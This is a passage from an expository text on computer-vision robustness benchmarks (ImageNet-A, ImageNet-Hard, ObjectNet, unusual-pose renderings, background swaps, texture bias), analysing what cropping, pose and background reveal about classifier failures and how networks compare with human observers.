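The last column divides each network's gain by its original error rate. Cropping helped every network but always removed less than a third of its errors. In a smaller check in *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, Borji (2023) hand-cropped 393 ImageNet-A photographs from 11 classes, and accuracy rose in every class.

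Cropping keeps the six networks in the same order but changes some of the gaps between them. EfficientNet-B7's lead over ResNet-50 shrinks from 38 points to 24. Part of the original lead arose because ResNet-50 was the model used to filter the photographs. SE-ResNeXt-101, which adds an attention module to ResNeXt-101, leads the plain version by 8 points on whole photographs and by 3 on crops. Much of the module's benefit on ImageNet-A may therefore come from suppressing the background.

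A hand-drawn box gives the network information it would not have in use, because the person who drew it knew the label. Li and colleagues also tried generating boxes automatically with Faster R-CNN, an object detector that proposes boxes and classifies the contents of each. They trained it on ImageNet pictures that already had boxes and took the class of its most confident detection as the answer. A detector built on ResNet-50 scored 10.2%. Using the detector's boxes raised the score of EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training, from 44.7% to 54.0%, the best result they knew of for a model trained only on ImageNet.

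### Surroundings or size

Cropping removes the background but also enlarges the object, because the network resizes every image to a fixed input size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues fed each crop to ResNet-50 with the object at roughly its size in the original picture. Accuracy was 16.9%, compared with 25.2% when they enlarged every crop to the full input size. They attribute the first 17 points mainly to removing the background and the other 8 to enlarging the object.

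That split is rough. The network accepted only certain input sizes, so they rounded each crop up to the next one, which could nearly double the object's width. Some of the 17 points may therefore be due to size. The two effects also depend on each other. Enlarging the whole photograph to 800 × 600 pixels, background included, brought ResNet-50's accuracy to only 3.9%, even after extra training at that resolution.

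The results vary with object size. In 41% of the photographs, the object spans no more than a quarter of the frame in either direction. Where it spans between a sixteenth and an eighth, accuracy was 7.6% with the background removed and 27.5% when the crop was also doubled in size. In 2,140 photographs, the object already spans more than half the frame. Only 12% of these were classified correctly after cropping, and doubling the size added two percentage points, so something other than framing must make most of them hard.

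Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied size, position and background separately. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with generated background, and pasted the objects back at a chosen size and position, either on their own background or on one from another picture. A ResNet-50 that scored 76.1% on the untouched pictures did as follows with the object in the centre:

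| Object's share of the picture | Own background | Another picture's background |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 65.9% | 46.6% |
| One sixteenth | 38.6% | 8.7% |

Moving the object to a corner lowered accuracy by about six points at most. Shrinking it lowered accuracy by 27 points even on its own background, a loss that can be explained without any shortcut. The wrong background lowered accuracy by 19 points with the larger object and 30 with the smaller one. The pasted rectangles look artificial, so these figures will not apply exactly to real photographs, but they suggest that a small object on an unusual background is harder to classify than an object with only one of those problems.

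### The best of 324 crops

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, let the network look at many parts of a picture instead of drawing a box. They resized each picture so that its shorter side had one of 36 lengths, from 10 to 1,024 pixels. At each scale they divided it into a 3 × 3 grid and took a crop of 224 × 224 pixels around the centre of each cell, adding black borders where the picture was too small. This gives 36 × 9 = 324 views, some zoomed in and some zoomed out. If $Z$ is the set of views, the best-crop score of a classifier $f$ on $n$ pictures is

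$$U(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{z\in Z}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(z(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. A picture counts as correct if even one of the 324 answers is right.

| Network | ImageNet: one crop / best crop | ImageNet-A: one crop / best crop | ObjectNet: one crop / best crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% / 90.0% | 1.8% / 42.2% | 14.2% / 59.7% |
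| ResNet-50 | 75.8% / 96.8% | 0.2% / 66.7% | 36.2% / 76.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% / 97.2% | 9.6% / 78.0% | 30.9% / 79.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% / 96.8% | 71.3% / 98.5% | 66.3% / 93.1% |

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to match images with text from the internet. It classifies images zero-shot, meaning it picks the class whose text description best fits the image, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples.

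These scores are upper bounds because they use the label to choose the crop. If a network answers "lynx" for one view and "park bench" for the other 323, the score counts the picture as correct, but someone with a new photograph would have no way of knowing which answer to believe. Luck also plays a part. A program that guessed independently among ImageNet-A's 200 classes would be right at least once in 324 attempts with probability

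$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{200}\right)^{324} \approx 80\%.$$

Taesiri and colleagues put the chance level at 100%, which assumes that the guesses never repeat. ResNet-50's 66.7% is below both chance figures. But overlapping crops tend to produce the same answer, so the network has far fewer than 324 independent attempts, and its score doesn't make it worse than guessing. Some of that score must still be luck, and it is unknown how much. Taesiri and colleagues also masked the labelled objects in ordinary ImageNet pictures. ViT-B/32 still got 9.7% of these right from a single crop and 39.7% when a correct answer from any crop counted.

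Zooming does more than provide extra guesses, however. With only the 36 most useful crops, ResNet-50 still reached 55.7% on ImageNet-A, compared with a chance level of 18% as calculated by Taesiri and colleagues. They used the labels to choose the 36 crops, but applied the same 36 to every picture.

To find out what an automatic method could recover, they took the network's most confident answer across the zoomed-in crops. They had selected these crops on ordinary ImageNet to avoid tuning the method to ImageNet-A. The table compares the result with the other attempts to improve ResNet-50's performance on ImageNet-A, though the versions of the network differ slightly.

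| Input to ResNet-50 | What chooses the region | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard central crop | Fixed rule | 0.2% |
| Whole picture at 800 × 600 pixels | Fixed rule | 3.9% |
| Detected boxes | Trained detector | 10.2% |
| Enlarged centre of the picture | Fixed rule | 14.6% |
| Most confident zoomed-in crop | The network's own confidence | 16.1% |
| Hand-drawn box | A person who knows the label | 25.2% |
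| Best of 36 crops | The label | 55.7% |
| Best of 324 crops | The label | 66.7% |

Pooling zoomed-out crops gave only 2.8%, so a new view of the picture is not enough to undo the original screening, and the gains from zooming in are mostly real. Accuracy with zooming in is still far below the best-crop score. On ObjectNet, where the best crop doubled ResNet-50's accuracy, picking the crop with the most confident prediction lowered it slightly, from 36.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by about 2.5 points. MEMO adjusts the network on each test picture until its predictions for 16 altered copies become confident and agree. With random zooms as the alterations, it raised a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0% to 1.3%.

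AlexNet, a network from 2012, reaches 90% accuracy on ImageNet when only the best of 324 crops is counted for each picture, about what leading networks of 2022 scored with one crop. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that much of the progress in between may have come from learning where to look, with little improvement in the features themselves. But picking the best crop requires knowing the correct label. When AlexNet's predictions were averaged over the zoomed-in crops, without using the label, its accuracy rose by less than a point, to 57.0%.

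### A bias towards the centre

The grid also shows how much the crop's position matters. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, the best-crop score is about 25 points higher at the central position than at the worst outer position. The gap is about 23 points on ObjectNet and between one and five points on the other sets. Taesiri and colleagues warn that a model could improve on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet by learning to zoom in on the middle, without getting better at recognising unusual objects.

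They call this a centre bias, but it probably also reflects object size. Fatima and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet objects are also mostly central and fill about half the picture on average. An off-centre crop will usually still contain part of an object that large, but may miss a small, central one completely.

Zooming in on the centre helped all the networks trained on ImageNet but lowered CLIP's accuracy on both sets. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP may already zoom internally, or that it needs some background to recognise an object, but their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

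### Building ImageNet-Hard

With the best crop of each image, CLIP classified 98.5% of ImageNet-A correctly, so few of those images remained hard once the framing was right. Taesiri and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-Hard from pictures that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong in all 324 views. They drew on ImageNet's validation set, ImageNet-V2 (a later test set collected by the same procedure), ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch. They also included six kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C, such as fog, snow and zoom blur, but regenerated them from the full photographs because the published versions are central crops that may have cut out the object.

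The screen left 13,925 images. The team removed 295 that were obviously unusable, including some that were entirely black, and the first author flagged 3,133 more as ambiguous. Three students checked all of the flagged images and 38 others checked 50 each. Based on these checks, the team removed 2,280. They also dropped 370 images from classes that overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The finished set has 10,980 images and uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

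In the first tests, with one standard crop per image, AlexNet scored 7.3%, ResNet-50 14.7% and ViT-B/32 18.5%. The best score was 39.0%, from EfficientNet-L2, which takes inputs of 800 × 800 pixels and scores 88.4% on ImageNet. Models with higher input resolution tended to do better, but EfficientNet-L2 is also a much larger network, so resolution alone can't explain its lead. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 1.9%, lower than AlexNet, mainly because it was the model used to filter the photographs. None of 68 related models from the OpenCLIP project reached 16%.

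If CLIP's answer doesn't match a photograph's label in any of the 324 views, bad framing is an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't show that the object is hard to recognise. The label may be wrong, and a mislabelled photograph stays in the set unless CLIP happens to give that wrong label for one of the views. Taesiri and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of the labels were noisy, while *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels at about 36%.

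### How much is left for shortcuts

Removing the surroundings raises ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by up to about 17 points, and enlarging the object adds 8 to 10. The network still misclassifies nearly three quarters of the photographs. The best-crop score suggests that framing matters much more, but it includes answers that were correct by chance and crops that nobody could have chosen without knowing the label.

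People can recognise most of the objects that ResNet-50 still misses after cropping. Li and colleagues took the cropped photographs, removed those with very small objects or that ResNet-50 now classified correctly, and framed the rest so that the object filled its usual share of the picture. On the resulting set of 3,286 images, ImageNet-A-Plus, EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.6%. Two trained volunteers scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600, and at least one of them was right on 92%. Both had passed a test on ordinary ImageNet pictures that two other volunteers failed, so they were better than average, but their scores make it unlikely that most of these pictures are unreadable or wrongly labelled.

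The results suggest that ImageNet-A is not mainly a test of background shortcuts. If misleading backgrounds caused most of the errors, cropping should have fixed most of them. Even some of the 17 points may come from photographs in which the network had named a second object that was really there.

Cropping removes a misleading background but doesn't restore the usual one, so a network that needs water in the picture to predict "stingray" would still fail on a cropped stingray. The missing background probably explains only a minority of the remaining errors. When Taesiri and colleagues masked everything outside the object's bounding box in ordinary ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 68.0%.

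Cropping also leaves in shortcuts that lie inside the box. In one ImageNet-A-Plus picture, ResNet-50 classified a monarch butterfly behind gauze as an apron, apparently because of the gauze's texture. Li and colleagues attribute the gap between networks and people to variation in the objects themselves, such as unusual angles and partly hidden objects. Cropping doesn't remove this variation, so it cannot show how much each kind contributes.

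## Putting objects in unusual positions and comparing classifiers with people

To measure how much viewing angle affects classifiers, researchers can fix the positions, viewpoints and surroundings in advance, then photograph or render objects to match. Cropping existing photographs can't test this because it leaves the angle unchanged. The researchers don't select images by a classifier's errors, so the test set doesn't disadvantage any one network the way ImageNet-A disadvantages ResNet-50, and its scores estimate accuracy on a population of images that the researchers have defined.

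### Photographing household objects to order

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their homes. Each assignment combined one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. The platform drew these at random, so a worker was as likely to be assigned a chair on its back in a washroom as an upright one in a living room.

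A worker picked one of ten objects and opened the task on a phone. The instructions named the object in a few words but almost never included a picture, because workers might have looked for an object that matched it. An animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, showed how to position the object. The box then appeared over the camera image so the worker could line the object up with it. Workers came within about 20 degrees of the assigned rotation.

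The team received 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and rejected about 48% of them. About 23% showed an object on a screen, usually because the worker didn't own the object. Another 20% came from workplaces where many people would have used the same backgrounds, and 10% showed the wrong room, a face or other private information. The team removed all the pictures of screens because models find them easy, regardless of how any model classified a particular picture. The checkers had instructions to be lenient, so that the set would not contain only objects that people recognise easily.

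The finished ObjectNet dataset has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. There are 600 possible combinations of room, viewpoint and rotation but only about 160 photographs per class, so each class covers at most roughly a quarter of the combinations. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the images. Each image has a one-pixel red border, which helps people find copies that have leaked into training data.

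The makers kept the photographs easy in other respects, with most objects near the centre and barely obscured. The set excludes anything fixed in place, fragile, dangerous or alive. Position still correlates somewhat with class because some objects are harder to turn than others.

### The drop and the three controls

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on ObjectNet images of the 113 classes the two datasets share. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet.

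To explain the drop, they took ResNet-152's accuracy in each setting, ranked the settings from best to worst within each class, and averaged over the classes. The best and worst settings differed by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. These differences are not shares of the drop, so their sum of 50 points does not measure how much of it the controls explain. If accuracy falls evenly from the best room to the worst, moving every object to its best room would gain only half of the 15 points for background. On the same assumption, the three controls together would account for about 25 points if their effects add.

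Ranking the settings after seeing the results also produces a gap by chance. Suppose a network is right 29% of the time in every room, which is ResNet-152's overall accuracy on these classes. A class with 164 photographs has about 41 per room, so the standard error for one room is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 7 \text{ points}.$$

The best of four such rooms will on average score about 15 points higher than the worst, even though the room makes no difference. For three viewpoints, the same calculation gives about 10 points. Noise would produce smaller differences for classes that the network nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so it may not explain the whole gap. But unless Barbu and colleagues corrected for noise, their figures are weak evidence that the room matters. The same problem weakens their claim that accuracy mostly returns to its usual level if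 one keeps only the better-performing settings.

Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet, adjusting only the last layer of ResNet-152. Eight photographs per class raised accuracy on the shared classes from 29% to 39%, 16 raised it to 45%, and 64 raised it to 50%. Earlier researchers had found that eight photographs per class added about 37 points on 11 other datasets. Barbu and colleagues conclude that ObjectNet is hard because of its controls, since a change in photographic style alone should have been easy to learn. However, the comparison is not quite even, because the gains elsewhere appear to start from networks trained on one example of each class, while this network had already been trained on the classes in ImageNet and had less left to learn.

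ObjectNet's makers hoped it would predict the performance users can expect in practice. It probably underestimates performance for most household uses, because objects in homes are mostly in their usual positions, such as chairs standing upright.

### Finding the object or recognising it

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, argues that Barbu and colleagues confused two tasks. Object recognition means naming an object that is already isolated, while object detection also means finding it among others. Barbu and colleagues call their networks "object detectors", although the networks only label whole images. A reviewer had already asked whether they meant "object recognition" (NeurIPS, 2019). Borji thinks the distinction matters because ImageNet photographs mostly show one object, and a network trained on them may fail in a cluttered room simply by naming something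 else that is there.

Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran six networks on the boxes alone. In his own tests, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the whole photographs. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. Compared with the whole-photograph figures that Barbu and colleagues had published, the gain was only 10 to 15 points, or roughly a quarter to a third of the drop. The two estimates differ because Borji's networks scored lower on whole photographs than Barbu's, possibly because he did not average over altered copies of each test image.

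He estimates that even if boxes added 30 points to the best published results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. So he agrees that ObjectNet is hard and disputes only how much of the difficulty comes from the objects. His boxes have the same drawbacks as the hand-drawn ones on ImageNet-A. He also compared boxed ObjectNet objects with whole ImageNet photographs, so his results don't show how the two sets would compare if both were boxed.

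Barbu and colleagues describe many of their backgrounds as not particularly cluttered. In an earlier version of *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) concedes that he had not counted the objects in the two sets, so his claim that ObjectNet is more cluttered is based on impression. He also shows photographs that people would struggle with, including one of a pet food container identifiable only by its printed label.

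### Rendering the same object at every angle

A photograph of a chair on its back in a washroom differs from an ImageNet chair in many ways at once. With a 3D model, researchers can turn the object and keep everything else the same. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn and colleagues rendered familiar objects in many poses over background images. Abbas and Deny (2022) report that Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 got most of those poses wrong. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, their paper, used the same rendering method to test 38 networks.

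Abbas and Deny used 17 objects, among them a tank, a forklift and a park bench. They turned each object about one of three axes and placed it on one of three backgrounds, two showing its usual surroundings and one plain grey, which gave 27,540 images. They chose only objects that a ResNet-50 classified correctly more than 90% of the time within 10 degrees of upright, so a later failure can't be due to a strange-looking 3D model that the network never recognised. They did not use the network's failures to choose the poses.

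Accuracy was an average of 29.5 points lower on the unusual poses than on the nearly upright ones. The drops ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points. The smallest was for Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained on 300 million extra images. Architecture and training objective made little difference. Training on much more data helped, but SWAG, a network trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, didn't beat EfficientNet-L2. Abbas and Deny point out that EfficientNet-L2's training included rotated and sheared images and SWAG's did not.

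Most networks did slightly better when an object was turned within the plane of the picture, as when someone tilts a photograph, than when it was turned in depth. All networks did worst when the object was turned about 90 degrees in depth, where the camera may see a long object end-on. At that angle, EfficientNet-L2 mistook a tank for a shield. A person would also make some of its mistakes, such as naming the wrong kind of shark when the hammerhead's head is out of sight.

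Abbas and Deny compared turning only the object with turning the whole picture. The weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright and lost accuracy when only the background turned, which suggests that they were using the background to identify the object. The best networks did better when everything turned together. They also improved when the natural background was removed, so an upright scene around a tilted object seems to have interfered with recognition.

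Turning the object about all three axes at once lowered accuracy further, and so did changing its size. For most networks, a simple product predicted the combined effect well:

$$a_{\text{both}} \approx a_{\text{turned}} \times a_{\text{resized}}.$$

A test that varies one condition at a time will understate how badly a network does when several change together. For example, a network that is right on 80% of turned objects and 70% of resized ones should be right on about 56% of objects with both changes, if the two cause errors independently. With turning and resizing combined, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points below the upright level. *SI-Score* (2021) varies size, position and angle in separate groups of images. It contains 611,608 images, made by pasting 614 cut-out objects onto 867 backgrounds.

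The drop was much smaller on real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from Common Objects in 3D, a collection of videos that workers filmed while walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy on these frames was only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNet-V2 photographs of the same ten classes, and four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both. Walking around a bench shows its back and sides but not its underside. The large failures therefore concern poses that rarely appear in ordinary photographs and videos, though a robot that handles objects or a car that approaches an overturned lorry may encounter them.

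### People and networks on the same poses

A low score shows a fault in the classifier only if people can do the task. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues report human accuracy of about 95%. They call the figure preliminary, and it comes from seven annotators who said which objects were present in the scene. Someone who lists several objects has more chances to include the right one than a network that gives a single answer.

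Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and networks the same test. They rendered 51 objects without any background, each in 180 random rotations, and classified the images with Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2. For each object they kept an upright view, a rotated view that EfficientNet got right and, for the 45 objects on which it made mistakes, a rotated view that it got wrong. This gave 147 images. The test offered two labels for each image, the correct one and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's top guesses, so guessing would score 50%.

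The participants were 24 students in Finland, aged 19 to 54. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by half a second of flickering coloured noise that interrupts further processing in the brain. They then repeated the test on the same images with no time limit, and took about two seconds per image on average.

| Who took the test | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
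| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With enough time, people recognised rotated objects as accurately as unrotated ones, so the images contain the information needed to recognise them. The five networks' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points when the objects were rotated. When people saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the networks.

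Ollikka and colleagues warn that the choice of poses may be unfair to networks, because nearly half of the rotated images are there precisely because a network failed on them. On the rotated images that EfficientNet got right, the other five averaged 80.0%, and on those it got wrong they averaged 54.2%, barely better than guessing. People did about equally well on both. EfficientNet fails on only about 14.5% of random poses, a rate that Ollikka and colleagues take from the earlier study of 17 objects. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives

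$$0.855 \times 80.0\% + 0.145 \times 54.2\% \approx 76\%.$$

On a random sample of poses, the networks would thus lose nearer 23 points than 32, still far more than people. Reweighting doesn't remove a second bias, which arises because EfficientNet also supplied the wrong labels used as answer options. One question offered "stretcher" and "matchstick" for a rotated stretcher, which most people can easily tell apart but a network that has detected thin rods would find hard to distinguish.

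The similar scores of networks and hurried people might suggest that both see in the same way. To check, Ollikka and colleagues measured how often two observers $i$ and $j$ were right or wrong on the same images, and corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa_{ij} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share of images on which both were right or both wrong, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the two accuracies. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of images by chance, which corresponds to $\kappa = 0$. The networks agreed with one another significantly more than with people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. Some of that agreement comes from the design, since half the images were chosen because EfficientNet got them right and half because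 it got them wrong, and similar networks will tend to split them the same way. But people and networks also failed on different kinds of images. Most people who saw the stretcher briefly recognised it, while all the networks got it wrong. A jellyfish with an outline like a lampshade fooled people but not networks. Ollikka and colleagues suspect that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail. They add that a proper test would need to vary texture and structure separately.

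The last three rows of the table are multimodal models, which take both images and text. Like people, they can use the two labels while processing the picture, whereas the five vision networks produce their scores before the labels are introduced. That may explain Gemini's result, but Ollikka and colleagues also consider it possible that Gemini's training data included the same objects, which were available online. Rewording the prompt lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% on the images that EfficientNet got wrong. The scores show that by 2024 the failure was no longer common to all models, but they are a poor guide to current models, because the makers of these have since replaced them.

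### Viewing time as a measure of difficulty

The time people need to recognise an image can serve as a measure of its difficulty that doesn't depend on any classifier. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), four of whom had also made ObjectNet, measured this time in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* They took 2,500 photographs from each of ImageNet and ObjectNet, in 50 classes that the two sets share, and showed them to 2,647 Mechanical Turk workers for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds. After each photograph, the worker picked one of the 50 class names. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration, which gave 200,382 judgements on the 4,771 photographs left after the team removed faulty ones. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of the viewers name it correctly.

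By this measure, ObjectNet is about as hard as ImageNet, and people are almost equally accurate on both. Photographs in which the object itself is hard to make out therefore can't explain the networks' drop on ObjectNet. This doesn't address Borji's concern about clutter, though, because Mayo and colleagues cropped every photograph to the object before showing it to people.

ImageNet and ObjectNet both consist mostly of easy images. Slightly under 90% of a typical score comes from images that people recognise quickly. Mayo and colleagues suspect this is partly because labelling usually requires several annotators to agree after a quick look, which tends to exclude hard images. ObjectNet's lenient checking was meant to prevent that, but its spread of difficulty is much like ImageNet's.

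Twelve people who took a version of the test in a laboratory were nearly 100% accurate when they had 10 seconds, even on the hardest images. Most networks did much worse on hard images than on easy ones, and the gap between their performance on ImageNet and ObjectNet widened as difficulty rose. In most model families, larger versions narrowed that gap on easy images but hardly at all on hard ones. CLIP was the exception and improved on both.

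Images that are hard for people also tend to be hard for networks. When people needed longer to recognise an image, a ResNet-50 also learned it later in training, reached its final prediction in a later layer and misclassified it after a smaller perturbation. Mayo and colleagues used these three properties together to sort images into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy. This is better than chance but leaves much of what makes an image hard for people unexplained.

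## Changing one cue at a time: backgrounds, textures and watermarks

A classifier may fail on a photograph because the object is small, turned or blurred, or because its surroundings are misleading, and a low overall score lumps all these failures together. To find out how much one cue matters, researchers make two versions of the same picture that differ only in that cue. In one version the cue matches the label, as when a cow stands on grass, and in the other it doesn't. A dark, badly posed cow is equally dark and badly posed in both, so those difficulties largely cancel when researchers subtract one accuracy from the other. The difference measures how far the classifier relies on the cue:

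$$G = a_{\text{match}} - a_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

In the earlier example of cows and camels, this cue gap is 100 points for the background-only classifier and zero for the shape-only one. The gap also determines how much accuracy changes when the population changes. By the formula in that example, a classifier with a gap of 20 points loses 9 points of accuracy when the share of animals on their usual background falls from 95% to 50%.

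A large gap is evidence of a shortcut only if the edit changes nothing but the cue and the cue is not part of the object. Real test sets meet both conditions only roughly.

### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle". They used a program to trace the outline of each object and discarded bad cut-outs from the test set by hand, which left 450 test pictures per class. To make empty backgrounds, they took other pictures and covered the object with a repeated strip of its surroundings. They then made two versions of each test picture, one with the object pasted onto a background from its own class and one with a background from a class drawn at random. They measured reliance on backgrounds by the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

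They tested five networks trained on ImageNet and five trained only on pictures of the nine classes. The table gives results for the weakest and strongest network in each group.

| Network | Original picture | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained, weakest | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| ImageNet-trained, strongest | 96.8% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |
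| Nine-class, weakest | 86.7% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |
| Nine-class, strongest | 97.6% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 |

Comparing results on the original pictures with those on the random backgrounds would exaggerate how much networks rely on backgrounds. The strongest ImageNet-trained network loses 19.2 points between the two, but it loses 11.4 of them even when the new background comes from the same class. Rough edges and repeated strips probably cause most of that first loss, though a different background from the same class may also be less helpful than the original. The same-class version controls for such artefacts. Without it, more than half of the drop would count as reliance on backgrounds, perhaps wrongly.

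The gap also has a small error in the other direction, because a background class drawn at random from nine matches the object's class one time in nine. The difference between matching and truly mismatched backgrounds should therefore be about nine eighths of the figure in the table.

A network can have a larger gap between its accuracy on matching and random backgrounds without doing worse on the random ones. The two strongest networks are almost equally accurate on random backgrounds, at 77.6% and 78.0%, but the nine-class network has the larger gap because it is more accurate on matching backgrounds. Someone choosing between the two needs both accuracies, because they would pick the wrong network if they looked only at the gap.

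It is unclear why ImageNet training produces smaller gaps. Xiao and colleagues found that training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more pictures hardly changed it. Training on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds nearly closed the gap. This raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on the original pictures.

They also report that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background in their collection made a network predict the background's class. This is a worst case over many attempts, and even the most effective insect background fooled the network on only about half of the other objects. They estimate that networks need the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. But they count a picture as needing its background if the network fails when the object is pasted onto a different background, so the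 pasting itself must account for some of the 35%.

Removing the object leaves a covered region that reveals the object's size. This may explain some of the 40% to 50% accuracy reached by networks trained on backgrounds alone, when guessing would give 11%. A network trained only on cut-out objects still scored about 23% on the background-only pictures. Researchers can also keep the object and remove the scene. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and random noise to isolate what the object contributes. Using three neutral backgrounds is sensible because any one of them may be unfamiliar to a network and affect its predictions.

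### When the background is good evidence

Xiao and colleagues note that people use backgrounds too, and may need them when an object is blurred or distorted. The cow and camel example shows how far this can go. Suppose the shape of an animal points to the right class 90% of the time, so that a cow-like shape favours "cow" by 9 to 1. If 95% of each animal's photographs show its usual background, sand favours "camel" by 19 to 1. When the two kinds of evidence are independent within each class, the odds multiply:

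$$\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid \text{cow-like shape, sand})}{P(\text{camel}\mid \text{cow-like shape, sand})} = \frac{9}{1}\times\frac{1}{19} \approx 0.47.$$

"Camel" is therefore the better answer, with a probability of about 68%. In that population, the best possible classifier would always follow the background and have a cue gap of 100 points. With a clearer view of the animal, say 99 to 1 for "cow", the best answer would be "cow".

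So a gap above zero is a problem only when the classifier is used on a population where the correlation is weaker, or when it follows the background despite a clearly visible object. Fatima and colleagues found that background cues in ImageNet tend to be stronger where the object is smaller, so the background is most useful to a network in the pictures where the object is hardest to make out. A single average gap hides this, so it would help to report the gap separately for large and small objects.

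### Shape against texture

In a cue-conflict picture, two cues point to different classes, and a classifier's answer shows which one prevails. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 such pictures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories. They used style transfer to repaint the objects with the textures, which produced the cat with elephant skin mentioned earlier. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so each network could recognise both cues before they were combined.

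People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture and said there was no right answer. If $n_s$ answers name the shape's class and $n_t$ name the texture's class, the shape bias is

$$B = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

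To test whether the training pictures cause the preference, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings. Its shape bias was 81%. The same architecture can thus learn either preference, which suggests that the preference comes from the training data. They also tested a network that uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its top-5 accuracy was 70.0% when they trained and tested it on ordinary ImageNet, and 10.0% when they trained and tested it on the repainted version. Local patterns are enough to classify much of ImageNet, so training on it does not require a network to use an object's overall shape.

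A preference for texture is not a shortcut under the narrower definition given earlier, since fur is part of a cat. It makes a classifier mislabel pictures that almost never occur outside a laboratory.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make three objections to the measurement itself. Style transfer copies colours and bits of outline along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the shape does. Finally, the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged their answers towards shape.

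One study removed cues one at a time instead of setting two against each other. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs, both unaltered and in four altered versions. Smoothing weakened the texture, and greyscale removed the colour. Shuffling the pieces of a 3 × 3 grid broke up the overall shape, and shuffling a 6 × 6 grid broke up the parts as well. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy with weakened texture and 83% on the 3 × 3 grid, but only 28% on the 6 × 6 grid, where people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62% on the 6 × 6 grid, so the weakness isn't inherent to the architecture.

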